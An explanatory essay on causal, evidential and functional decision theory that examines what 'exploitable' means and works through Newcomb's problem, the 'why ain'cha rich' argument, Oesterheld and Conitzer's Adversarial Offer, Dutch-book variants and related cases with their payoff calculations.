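# Which decision theories count as exploitable: the disagreement and the standards behind it

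## What are the three decision theories, and what is meant by exploiting one?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that can weigh options and act on them, ought to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. The orthodox rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about how to calculate that value when somebody can predict the choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two established answers, and functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival to both. Defenders of each theory have cases in which followers of another seem to lose money needlessly, and a theory with this fault is often called "exploitable".

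To find the expected value of an act, you multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Buying a $1 ticket with a one-in-four chance of paying $3 has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1, or minus 25 cents. Strictly, the calculation uses utility, a measure of how much the agent wants an outcome, but most writers on these puzzles use dollars instead.

### The act as cause and the act as evidence

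The probabilities used to evaluate an act have to depend on that act in some way. Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. He needs the probability of passing *if* he studies, and the theories disagree about how to interpret that "if".

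On one reading, it is how likely he is to pass given the information that he studies, so his studying counts as evidence. This usually works, but an act can be evidence of something it has no power to change. Weirich illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

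Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the difference into two formulas. Split the state of the world into the factors K that the act cannot affect, which include everything already settled, and the factors C that it can. Write u for utility and Pr for the agent's probabilities. The value of an act A under EDT is then

V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) · Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

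and under CDT it is

U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) · Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A).

The EDT and CDT formulas share the same inner sum, which evaluates what the act would lead to given one fixed background K. They differ only in how much weight each background gets. A follower of EDT weights K by Pr(K | A), its probability given that she does A. A follower of CDT weights it by Pr(K), reasoning that her act cannot affect which background obtains. When the act gives no evidence about K, as in most everyday decisions, the two weights are equal and the theories give the same advice.

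### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the weights differ is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

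Whether the opaque box is full is a K factor, since the predictor filled it or left it empty before the agent chose. Under EDT the agent conditions on her own choice:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So she one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their discussion of EDT, evidently a slip, as they give $990,000 for the same sum under FDT.) They add that if the agent is already certain she will two-box, probabilities conditional on her one-boxing are undefined, so she cannot compare the two options. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

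A CDT agent assigns the same probability p to the opaque box being full whichever act she is considering. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p. So she two-boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she will usually find the opaque box empty. Philosophers still dispute which of the two agents has chosen well.

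### Where functional decision theory draws the line

Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to win what the one-boxer wins, but without using EDT's reasoning. They start from the premise that a good predictor must have something like a working model of how the agent decides. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, yet both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, because both compute the same function. An agent who follows FDT therefore asks what would happen if her decision procedure, wherever anybody runs or models it, gave the output "one box" or "two boxes", rather than what would happen if her body took one box or two.

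In terms of the formulas, as Isaacs and Levinstein explain, FDT has CDT's equation with the line between K and C in a new place. K now holds only what does not depend on the output of the procedure, which we can write as K′:

F(A) = Σ_K′ Pr(K′) · Σ_C′ Pr(C′ | K′, A) · u(K′, C′, A).

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction now counts as depending on the agent's decision procedure, though not on her physical act, because the predictor consulted a model of that procedure. K′ still includes whether the predictor is accurate this time, which has probability 0.99. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT.

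It would be easy to conclude that FDT is EDT in new clothes. The smoking lesion problem, an older puzzle with deliberately fictional medicine, shows otherwise. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. On the simple version of EDT she abstains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. On CDT she smokes, since abstaining cures nothing. On FDT she also smokes: the lesion is not a model of her reasoning, and no output of her procedure would remove it. (Some evidentialists answer that the agent can already feel her craving, so that the act itself brings no further news. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, a version of EDT with this repair allows smoking, but it also leads to two-boxing.)

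FDT is incomplete in a way the other two theories are not, because it requires reasoning about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has a general method for doing that. If a procedure in fact outputs "one box", then the claim that it outputs "two boxes" is mathematically false, just like the claim that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the related task of finding out what depends on a procedure's output perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal and later put his objections online as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), objects that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a contradiction, so on that reading the theory gives no advice. The disputes over exploitation mostly concern textbook cases, where it is clear which answer FDT is meant to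 give.

### Updateless agents

Whichever of the three theories one adopts, there is also a choice about how to treat observations. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees the million.

When the agent can see the money, followers of CDT and of EDT both take everything. The causal reasoning is as before, but the evidential reasoning has changed, because the agent learns nothing more about the money from her own act. An updateless agent instead compares whole policies, which are rules of the form "if I see this, I do that", by their expected value before she looked, and she follows the best one even after looking. At 99% accuracy, always taking both boxes is worth $11,000. Leaving the $1,000 when the million is there, and taking it when the million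 is missing, is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, so she leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that to take only one box when the million is in view, the agent has to evaluate policies instead of single acts and also stop conditioning on what she has observed. If she chooses a policy but still conditions on seeing the million, she takes both boxes. The paper also shows that both of the older theories have updateless versions. An agent who follows updateless CDT takes one box even in the original problem, because her policy, unlike her act, came before the prediction and helped cause it.

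FDT also has a wider notion of dependence, which updatelessness alone does not supply. The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of herself in another room, shows the difference. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An updateless follower of CDT still defects, because her policy does not physically cause her twin's. A follower of FDT cooperates, because the same decision function determines both choices. The table gives MacDermott and colleagues' results.

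| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

They count FDT as updateless throughout. The formula in the 2017 paper selects an act for the current observation, not a whole policy. However, Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer the policy version and that the difference does not matter to their cases.

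### What "exploitable" can mean

The mildest complaint is that the agent misses a gain. She ends with less than another kind of agent would have received, but gives up nothing she already had. The usual example is the two-boxer who goes home with $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein make this kind of complaint in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) when they object that CDT prescribes "low-scoring actions" where high scores are possible.

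Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, use a stricter standard. They look for a voluntary loss, in which the agent loses money when she could have walked away and lost nothing. Newcomb's problem does not involve such a loss, because a follower of CDT can foresee that the opaque box will be empty and would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. Their reason for the stricter standard is partly practical. Hardly anyone expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, so a person could stick with CDT on the ground that two-boxing will never cost her anything. But if CDT leads her to hand money to someone else, that person has a motive to create the situation in which she does so.

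A voluntary loss may be certain or merely expected, and the parties to this debate disagree about how to compute expected losses. The same purchase can have a negative expected value when the buyer weights the background by Pr(K | A) and a positive one when she uses Pr(K). A Dutch book avoids this dispute because it is a set of offers, each acceptable to the agent when made, that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar case, the money pump. Somebody finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she swaps it for B and B for C, then pays a small fee to get A back. She was content with every trade, but she ends up where she started minus the fee, and she is worse off however expectations are computed.

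Sometimes, though, the complaint is about which standard to judge a choice by. On the precommitment standard, a choice is good if it belongs to the policy the agent would have bound herself to at some earlier time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this standard on the grounds that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it should be rational to act, predictably, as though one had. On the act-time standard, a choice is good if it has the best expected outcome given everything the agent knows when she makes it. If an agent sees that both transparent boxes are full, taking both meets only the act-time standard, while leaving the $1,000 meets only the precommitment standard. Weirich describes how a causal decision theorist can keep part of both standards, by granting that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but holding that the act of one-boxing is not rational.

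These meanings overlap in the literature. Oesterheld and Conitzer write that a seller can "exploit CDT agents", meaning that the agents voluntarily accept an expected loss, and then extend this result into a Dutch book. Isaacs and Levinstein fault EDT because its follower will pay a dollar to tamper with a signal of bad news while doing nothing about the bad news. He does lose money, but their complaint is that he bought only a change in his own information. Soares and Fallenstein also bring a blackmail case against EDT.

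Schwarz uses his own blackmail case to argue that FDT is exploitable. A victim can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, and is certain that nothing similar will happen again. A follower of FDT refuses, because a blackmailer who is good at predicting people seldom bothers those who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." By the act-time standard, she accepts ruin that a dollar would have prevented, but by the precommitment standard, the exploitable person is the one who pays, because the blackmailer chose her for being someone who would. The two sides can agree on every payoff in the case, and Schwarz admits that neither can prove its judgement right from neutral premises.

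## Are two-boxers exploited in Newcomb's problem?

The case against two-boxers starts from the fact that they nearly always leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000, while one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000. Evidentialists have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for evidential decision theory (EDT). Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, says it is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in the book.

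Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, restates Ahmed and Price's version in steps, which come to this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box receive more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so, including the person about to choose.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.
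5. If everyone knows that a strategy does better on average, it is rational to play it. So two-boxing is irrational.

The gap between one-boxers' and two-boxers' average winnings depends on the predictor's accuracy. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes, assumes 90% accuracy. One-boxing then averages $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Erica talks about averages because anybody can be lucky once. Luck affects the average less as the number of rounds grows, and she thinks that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly.

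Causalists accept the first three steps but reject the fifth. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that a common defense of the fifth step begs the question. If "does better on average" means "has the higher expected return", then the step amounts to the claim that EDT is correct, because an act's expected return is its value under EDT. He suggests reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation instead. One-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally and two-boxers do not.

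### Riches reserved for the irrational

Lewis gives the classic reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. They are poor, he says, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes the moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if a good enough predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will end up richer. Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded" to "rewarded", which might suggest that one-boxing causes the million to be there.

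James Joyce gave a related answer in his 1999 book on causal decision theory. As Oesterheld and Conitzer report it, the two-boxer makes the best of her situation, holding fixed whether the million is there. The one-boxer does not, but she started in a better situation.

Lewis did not claim to have refuted anyone. He asked whether an evidentialist must at least concede the general point, that a predictor can arrange for rational people to end up poor whatever rationality turns out to be. He decided, with regret, that she need not. Suppose a predictor tries to do to the evidentialist what Newcomb's predictor does to the causalist. He announces that he will leave the million if and only if he predicts the choice that EDT calls irrational. Write M for "the million is there". Under EDT, one-boxing is irrational just when Pr(M | one box) is less than Pr(M | two boxes) + 0.001, where 0.001 is the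 $1,000 as a fraction of the million. There are three possibilities:

- One-boxing is irrational. Then the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers, so Pr(M | one box) is close to 1 and Pr(M | two boxes) close to 0. But that makes one-boxing rational.
- Two-boxing is irrational. Then the million goes to two-boxers, which makes two-boxing rational.
- The two choices tie, so neither is irrational. Then the predictor never leaves the million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000, so they do not tie.

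The announcement therefore contradicts itself. Once an evidentialist learns which choice goes with riches, she considers that choice rational, so unlike the two-boxer, she can never expect to be poor because she chose rationally. (Some people suggested to Lewis that she might be certain of two-boxing, which would leave Pr(M | one box) undefined. He answered that someone who is certain what she will do has stopped deliberating.) The evidentialist can consistently keep treating riches as a sign of rationality, and the causalist can consistently keep denying that they are, which Lewis called a standoff.

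### Whose fortunes can be compared?

Even an evidentialist cannot hold that the richer person always chose better. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica and Chloe have also played a version with two transparent boxes. Erica saw that the million was missing. A third player, Fred, saw the million, took only that box and left the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees with Chloe that Fred chose badly, although he went home richer than she did. She explains that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence. In her view, two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. An updateless agent, however, would defend Fred's choice.

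Under that rule, Erica can compare herself with Chloe because neither could see into the opaque box. Chloe wants a stricter rule, under which a comparison is fair only if both players had the same money in front of them.

Wells argues for something like Chloe's rule with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, and Green takes both. Blue makes $1,000,000 nearly every month and Green makes $1,000. Blue still gives up $1,000 a month, and Green could not have done any better. Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor forecasts one-boxing when a brain scan shows a neural property, E, that one-boxers tend to have. Wells thinks the riches have the same explanation in both cases, which is that people with E, like people with blue eyes, get the opportunity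 to win $1,000,000.

The analogy is good, but it has a gap that an evidentialist will notice. As Wells himself says, EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, because the agent knows the colour of her own eyes and learns nothing about the box from her choice. In Newcomb's problem she does not know whether she has E, and her choice is evidence about it. Treating E as part of her circumstances anyway requires assuming that whatever she cannot causally affect should play no role in judging her decision, which causalists already believe. So Bluecomb explains very clearly why the millions do not persuade causalists, but I doubt it gives an evidentialist a reason to agree with them.

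Ahmed, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives another argument against this "opportunity defence". In a Frankfurt case, someone does something of his own accord, but a hidden party would have made him do it if he had wavered. Those who use such cases typically say that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this cannot also say that the two-boxer had no opportunity to get more than $1,000. A causalist can avoid the argument by holding that the person in a Frankfurt case did have an opportunity to do otherwise.

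Gallow's Chloe tries several ways of equalizing the opportunities, but each has problems. She ends up crediting a choice only for the wealth it creates, which is the difference between what the agent got and what she would have got from the same boxes by choosing otherwise. At 90% accuracy, a one-boxer has an average of $901,000 available and leaves $1,000 of it behind, while a two-boxer has an average of $101,000 available and takes it all. Chloe compares the one-boxer to an heir, whose fortune is little evidence of how well he invests.

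Erica uses two envelopes to show that following this standard can earn less money. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, again 90% reliable, forecast that the player would take Y, and nothing otherwise. Players who take X average $10, while players who take Y always get $20. But players who take X pass up only $10 on average, whereas players who take Y pass up $70, because X would have brought them an average of $90. Chloe's standard therefore requires her to take X, and she accepts that she will average half as much as Erica.

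By the end, Erica and Chloe see that they disagree about whether one can take credit for something one did not cause. Erica agrees that leaving the $1,000 did not cause the million to be there, but she takes credit for the million because she thinks it is enough that leaving the $1,000 is evidence of it. Chloe cannot understand this. Neither persuades the other, and more data about average winnings would not help, because Chloe knew the averages from the start.

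### A case in which the evidentialist ends up poorer

If wealth is a sign of rationality, causalists would want a case in which they end up richer. Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008, but Ahmed and Price objected that his example is subtly incoherent and that he averaged the returns over the wrong population of acts. Wells then proposed another, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which a fair coin determines what is in the box.

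If the coin lands heads, the box contains a check for $6,000, and if it lands tails, an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can choose to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free averages $1,000 and paying for it averages −$2,000, so if nothing else is added to the case, everyone takes it for free.

Wells adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy. If the box holds the check and the forecast is "free", the predictor turns the light on. If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is "buy", the light stays off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to decide whether to turn the light on. The agent can look at the light at no cost before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

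Suppose the predictor is never wrong. The table gives the value of each act under EDT once the agent has looked.

| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, buying is evidence that the predictor forecast buying, and given that forecast, the light can be on only if the box holds the check. Buying therefore yields a sure $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice, so its expected value is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. When the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000 from the invoice, while buying leaves a one-in-three chance of the check and an expected loss of about $3,667, including the price. A follower of EDT therefore buys whether the light is on or off. Wells shows that the same holds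 at 99% accuracy, where the rounded expected values are $2,900 for buying and $2,700 for taking the box for free with the light on, and −$3,700 and −$3,900 with it off.

The evidentialist can work out beforehand that if she looks, she will buy the box and average −$2,000. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and average $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. So she pays the fee. A follower of CDT reasons that the contents are already settled, so paying $3,000 for a box she could take for free is a waste whatever the light shows. She looks, takes the box for free and averages $1,000. Both agents had the same chance of the check, so Wells concludes that the evidentialist cannot attribute her worse average to worse opportunities, and he gives up EDT.

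One reply is that the evidentialist loses only because she cannot bind herself in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the causalist cannot bind herself either and still does better, so this inability cannot explain the difference. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells's example yields four possible decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two agents face different first choices, because each knows which theory she will follow at the second stage.

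Weatherson points out that this complaint would also undermine the original argument, because in Newcomb's problem the two-boxer believes she is looking at an empty box and the one-boxer believes she is looking at a full one. An evidentialist who rejects Wells's comparison for this reason seems bound to reject the comparison in her own argument too.

Weatherson also has a case that avoids the complaint. A player called Chooser sees the result of a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted Chooser's strategy almost perfectly but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

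| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everybody announces Up. On tails, a follower of EDT announces Down, because she expects the demon to have foreseen it and to guess correctly. She then gets 44, and her average over heads and tails is 42. Weatherson compares her with a follower of one causal theory, Gallow's, who announces Up on tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, so this second follower averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

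Weatherson does not take this to refute EDT. EDT would do better if the 400 were below 60, but that number matters only if the coin lands heads, in which case both theories recommend the same choice. Comparing average wealth tests which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, and neither theory recommends choosing on that basis. He allows that followers of functional decision theory, who do care about this, may still be entitled to the argument.

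### What does a two-boxer pay?

All these comparisons concern how much people end up with, which is a separate question from whether anyone has exploited the two-boxer. The predictor takes nothing from her. She stakes nothing and leaves at least $1,000 richer.

An organizer could not profit from a two-boxer by charging admission either. Oesterheld and Conitzer say she would pay at most $1,000 to play, which assumes that the prediction is close to certain. At 90% accuracy she expects $101,000 and would pay up to that amount, but the organizer would pay her the same amount on average. If the ticket costs $500,000, a one-boxer buys it and gains $400,000 on average, while the two-boxer declines. She forgoes a gain but suffers no voluntary loss. To profit from her, a seller needs different payoffs, such as those in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer.

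She might, however, pay to become a one-boxer before the prediction, while the change could still influence it. At 90% accuracy, the change would raise her expected winnings from $101,000 to $900,000, so she would pay up to $799,000. The evidentialist would also pay in Viewcomb, another of Wells's variants, where the agent can look into the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she too would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. Both agents would pay to keep their own theory from guiding a later choice, and both expect to gain by doing so. Wells concedes that when the fee is small, evidentialists still end up richer than causalists in Viewcomb.

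### Predictors that could exist

Ahmed has called even the 90% version of the problem science fiction that no real person will ever face. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) disagrees. The predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to give different advice, and with the usual prizes that means slightly better than chance. Neal, a statistician, argues that a predictor could reach that accuracy with present-day methods, by examining people, looking into their histories and using ordinary statistical patterns. But he thinks nobody is likely to run the experiment, for practical, ethical and financial reasons.

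His strict conditions require that participants have ample time to think after the boxes have been filled, and that nothing they know about themselves, including which way they are leaning, changes how likely the prediction is to be right given their choice. Without the second condition, the problem can become Bluecomb. For example, if a participant knew her school grades and knew that the predictor used nothing else, she would learn nothing more about the box from her choice.

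Neal hopes everyone will see that taking both boxes is the right choice in these realistic settings. Imagining an ordinary predictor who relies on examinations and records probably does make the million feel less like a prize for one-boxing. But at 60% accuracy, one-boxers would still do better on average, receiving $600,000 to two-boxers' $401,000, so an evidentialist can repeat her argument with smaller numbers.

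Neal treats nearly perfect prediction separately, arguing that a predictor could achieve it only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious too. A person deciding between the boxes could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares what the original takes home, choosing one box has an even chance of putting $1,000,000 in the box and an even chance of costing $1,000. CDT then tells her to take one box because her choice might fill it, even if she is unmoved by how many one-boxers have become rich.

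## Can causal decision theorists be made to pay for a losing bet?

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist misses out on a gain but doesn't lose money. Oesterheld and Conitzer changed the payoffs so that he spends his own money on something he will consider a bad buy as soon as he has paid. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. So only box 2 contains money if she expected him to buy box 1, and both boxes do if she expected him to buy neither. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and the buyer has no coin or other random device whose outcome she could not foresee.

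### Why he buys

The box he buys is empty if the seller predicted him correctly and holds $3 if she did not. Her expected profit on a sale is therefore $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25, and his expected loss is the same. A follower of EDT treats each purchase as evidence about the prediction. He calculates an expected value of −$0.25 for buying either box and $0 for buying neither, so he walks away. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect followers of other one-boxing theories, including FDT, to do the same.

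A follower of CDT cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he uses the probabilities he had for it before choosing. Write p₁ for his probability that she predicted box 1, p₂ for box 2 and p₀ for neither. These add up to 1. Box 1 has money in it unless she predicted box 1, and likewise for box 2, so

Pr(money in box 1) + Pr(money in box 2) = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1.

His probabilities that each box holds $3 add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be ½ or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, $0.50 more than its price, and walking away is worth nothing, so he buys a box. This holds whatever he thinks the seller predicted. For example, if he is 60% confident that she predicted box 1 and 40% confident that she predicted box 2, box 2 is worth $1.80 to him.

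Once he has paid, he treats his purchase as evidence, as he would any other fact. He now thinks the box has a 25% chance of holding the $3, so he values it at $0.75, as the seller did all along. He could have foreseen this change of mind, but under CDT it gives him no reason to refuse, because the prediction was already fixed.

The seller can profit with much less than 75% accuracy if she adjusts the prize. Suppose she is right with probability ½ + ε and puts x dollars, instead of $3, in each box she expects him to leave. He is sure to find some box worth buying if ½x is more than $1, so x has to be above 2. She makes a profit on average if (½ − ε)x is less than $1, so x has to be below 2/(1 − 2ε). Some prize meets both conditions whenever ε is above zero. At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04. If she uses $2.02, he thinks one of the boxes is worth at least a cent more than its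 price, and she earns about a cent per sale on average. Because he is sure to buy, she would be right half the time if she picked a box at random, so she only has to predict slightly better than that.

### Paying to avoid the offer

The purchase is a bad one only if the buyer should use the evidential expectation, and causalists deny that he should. If the predictor were perfect, the Adversarial Offer would be a sure loss and the dispute over expectations would not matter. To get a sure loss with a fallible predictor, Oesterheld and Conitzer added a decision before the sale. The more obvious method is to let the buyer return his box for a small fee afterwards, since he will regret buying it, but he knows all the rules in advance, so he might foresee the return and never buy.

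The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is due on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that if the sale goes ahead, he will buy a box. On Monday he judges that purchase as he would judge a stranger's. The box costs $1 and has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He pays the $0.20 because it is the smaller loss.

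The charge against the buyer depends on the fact that he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. If every course had cost him at least $0.20, paying it would have been simple prudence. Instead he ends up $0.20 poorer whatever the seller predicted and whatever the boxes contain, so he loses money however expected value should be calculated. He knows this on Monday, but he still follows his theory and pays, because he correctly expects that he would otherwise accept Tuesday's offer. The free way out may make it odd to call this a Dutch book. He also accepts only one offer, whereas the victim of an ordinary Dutch book accepts several bets.

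Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller need not know more about the boxes' contents than the buyer does, because a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over closed. This is their reply to the possible objection that a bookie is not supposed to know more than her customer.

The mistake, if there is one, is not Monday's payment either. Someone who followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would switch to CDT overnight would also pay the $0.20, to keep himself from buying a box on Tuesday. The seller hopes that he will refuse, because a sale on Tuesday earns her $0.25 on average.

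### Other routes to the same result

Several people reached similar cases at about the same time. Stuart Armstrong described an almost identical offer on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Abram Demski used side bets in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post that drew on correspondence with Oesterheld and that Demski has since replaced with a revised argument. The post starts from an old puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted whether the agent will stay or run and is waiting for her in the predicted place. Before she acts, a follower of CDT thinks she has a 50% chance of escaping whichever she does. A bookie lets her add a bet to her choice, which costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if she survives. She accepts because her causal estimate of its value is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5. Once she has acted, she expects Death to have predicted her correctly, so she gladly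 accepts half a unit in return for giving up 3 if she survives. She loses half a unit overall whether she lives or dies, because the two payments of 3 cancel out if she lives and neither is made if she dies.

She can foresee the second deal, but the bookie will offer it whether or not she takes the first bet, so she has no reason to turn the first one down. However, the amount the bookie can extract shrinks with the probability of the act in question, to almost nothing for an act she almost never performs. A commenter pointed out that adding a bet can change which act is best, so the argument may not cover every case in which causal and evidential expectations differ. Demski suggested making the bets very small.

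Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* uses a case he had published earlier with Wells. The agent can take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. A predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. He put all of it in A if he predicted she would take B, all of it in B if he predicted A, and $50 in each if he predicted the envelope. Whatever she believes about the prediction, the values of the two boxes under CDT add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more to her. She therefore never takes the envelope, and the box she takes is nearly always empty.

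Spencer then gives her a choice between Room 1, which pays $35, and Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater. She knows that in Room 2 she would pick a box and probably get nothing, so she takes the $35. This violates his Guaranteed Principle, under which a rational agent strictly prefers a decision where some option is sure to pay a given sum to one where every option pays less. In dollars, she has only forgone a gain of $5. But as in the two-day offer, she gives up money to protect herself from her own next decision, and Spencer thinks a rational agent never needs to do that. A causalist who valued present and future acts in the same way could satisfy the principle in this case, though not in every case.

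### A sure loss without an adversary

In all these cases, somebody predicts the agent's choice and arranges the payoffs against her, but Ahmed's insurance problem does not need such a person. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) presents a version with a lesion, as in the smoking lesion problem. Here the lesion harms only people who smoke. Smoking is worth $1 to someone without the lesion and −$1 to someone with it, and abstaining is worth $0. Over three quarters of smokers have the lesion, but fewer than a quarter of non-smokers do.

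After choosing, but before learning whether she has the lesion, the agent may bet that she is typical, meaning that she has the lesion if she smoked or lacks it if she abstained. She gains $0.50 if she is right and loses $1.50 if she is wrong. The table gives her total.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Smoke, no bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Abstain and bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
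| Abstain, no bet | $0 | $0 |

The bet breaks even at exactly 75%, so she should take it whatever she did first. CDT and EDT agree on this, because her first choice is now in the past and counts as evidence under both. They disagree about the first choice. An EDT follower abstains, which is favorable evidence about the lesion, and then bets.

Whether a follower of CDT smokes depends on p, her probability before choosing that she has the lesion, and on whether she foresees the bet. If she ignores the coming bet, smoking is worth 1 − 2p, so she smokes when p is below ½. If she foresees that she will bet, smoking guarantees a loss of $0.50, while abstaining is worth 0.5 − 2p, so she smokes when p is above ½. In both cases, after smoking she bets and is certain to lose $0.50, though she could have lost nothing by neither smoking nor betting. A follower of CDT who foresees the bet and has p below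 ½ avoids this sure loss, because she abstains from smoking and then bets, as the evidentialist does.

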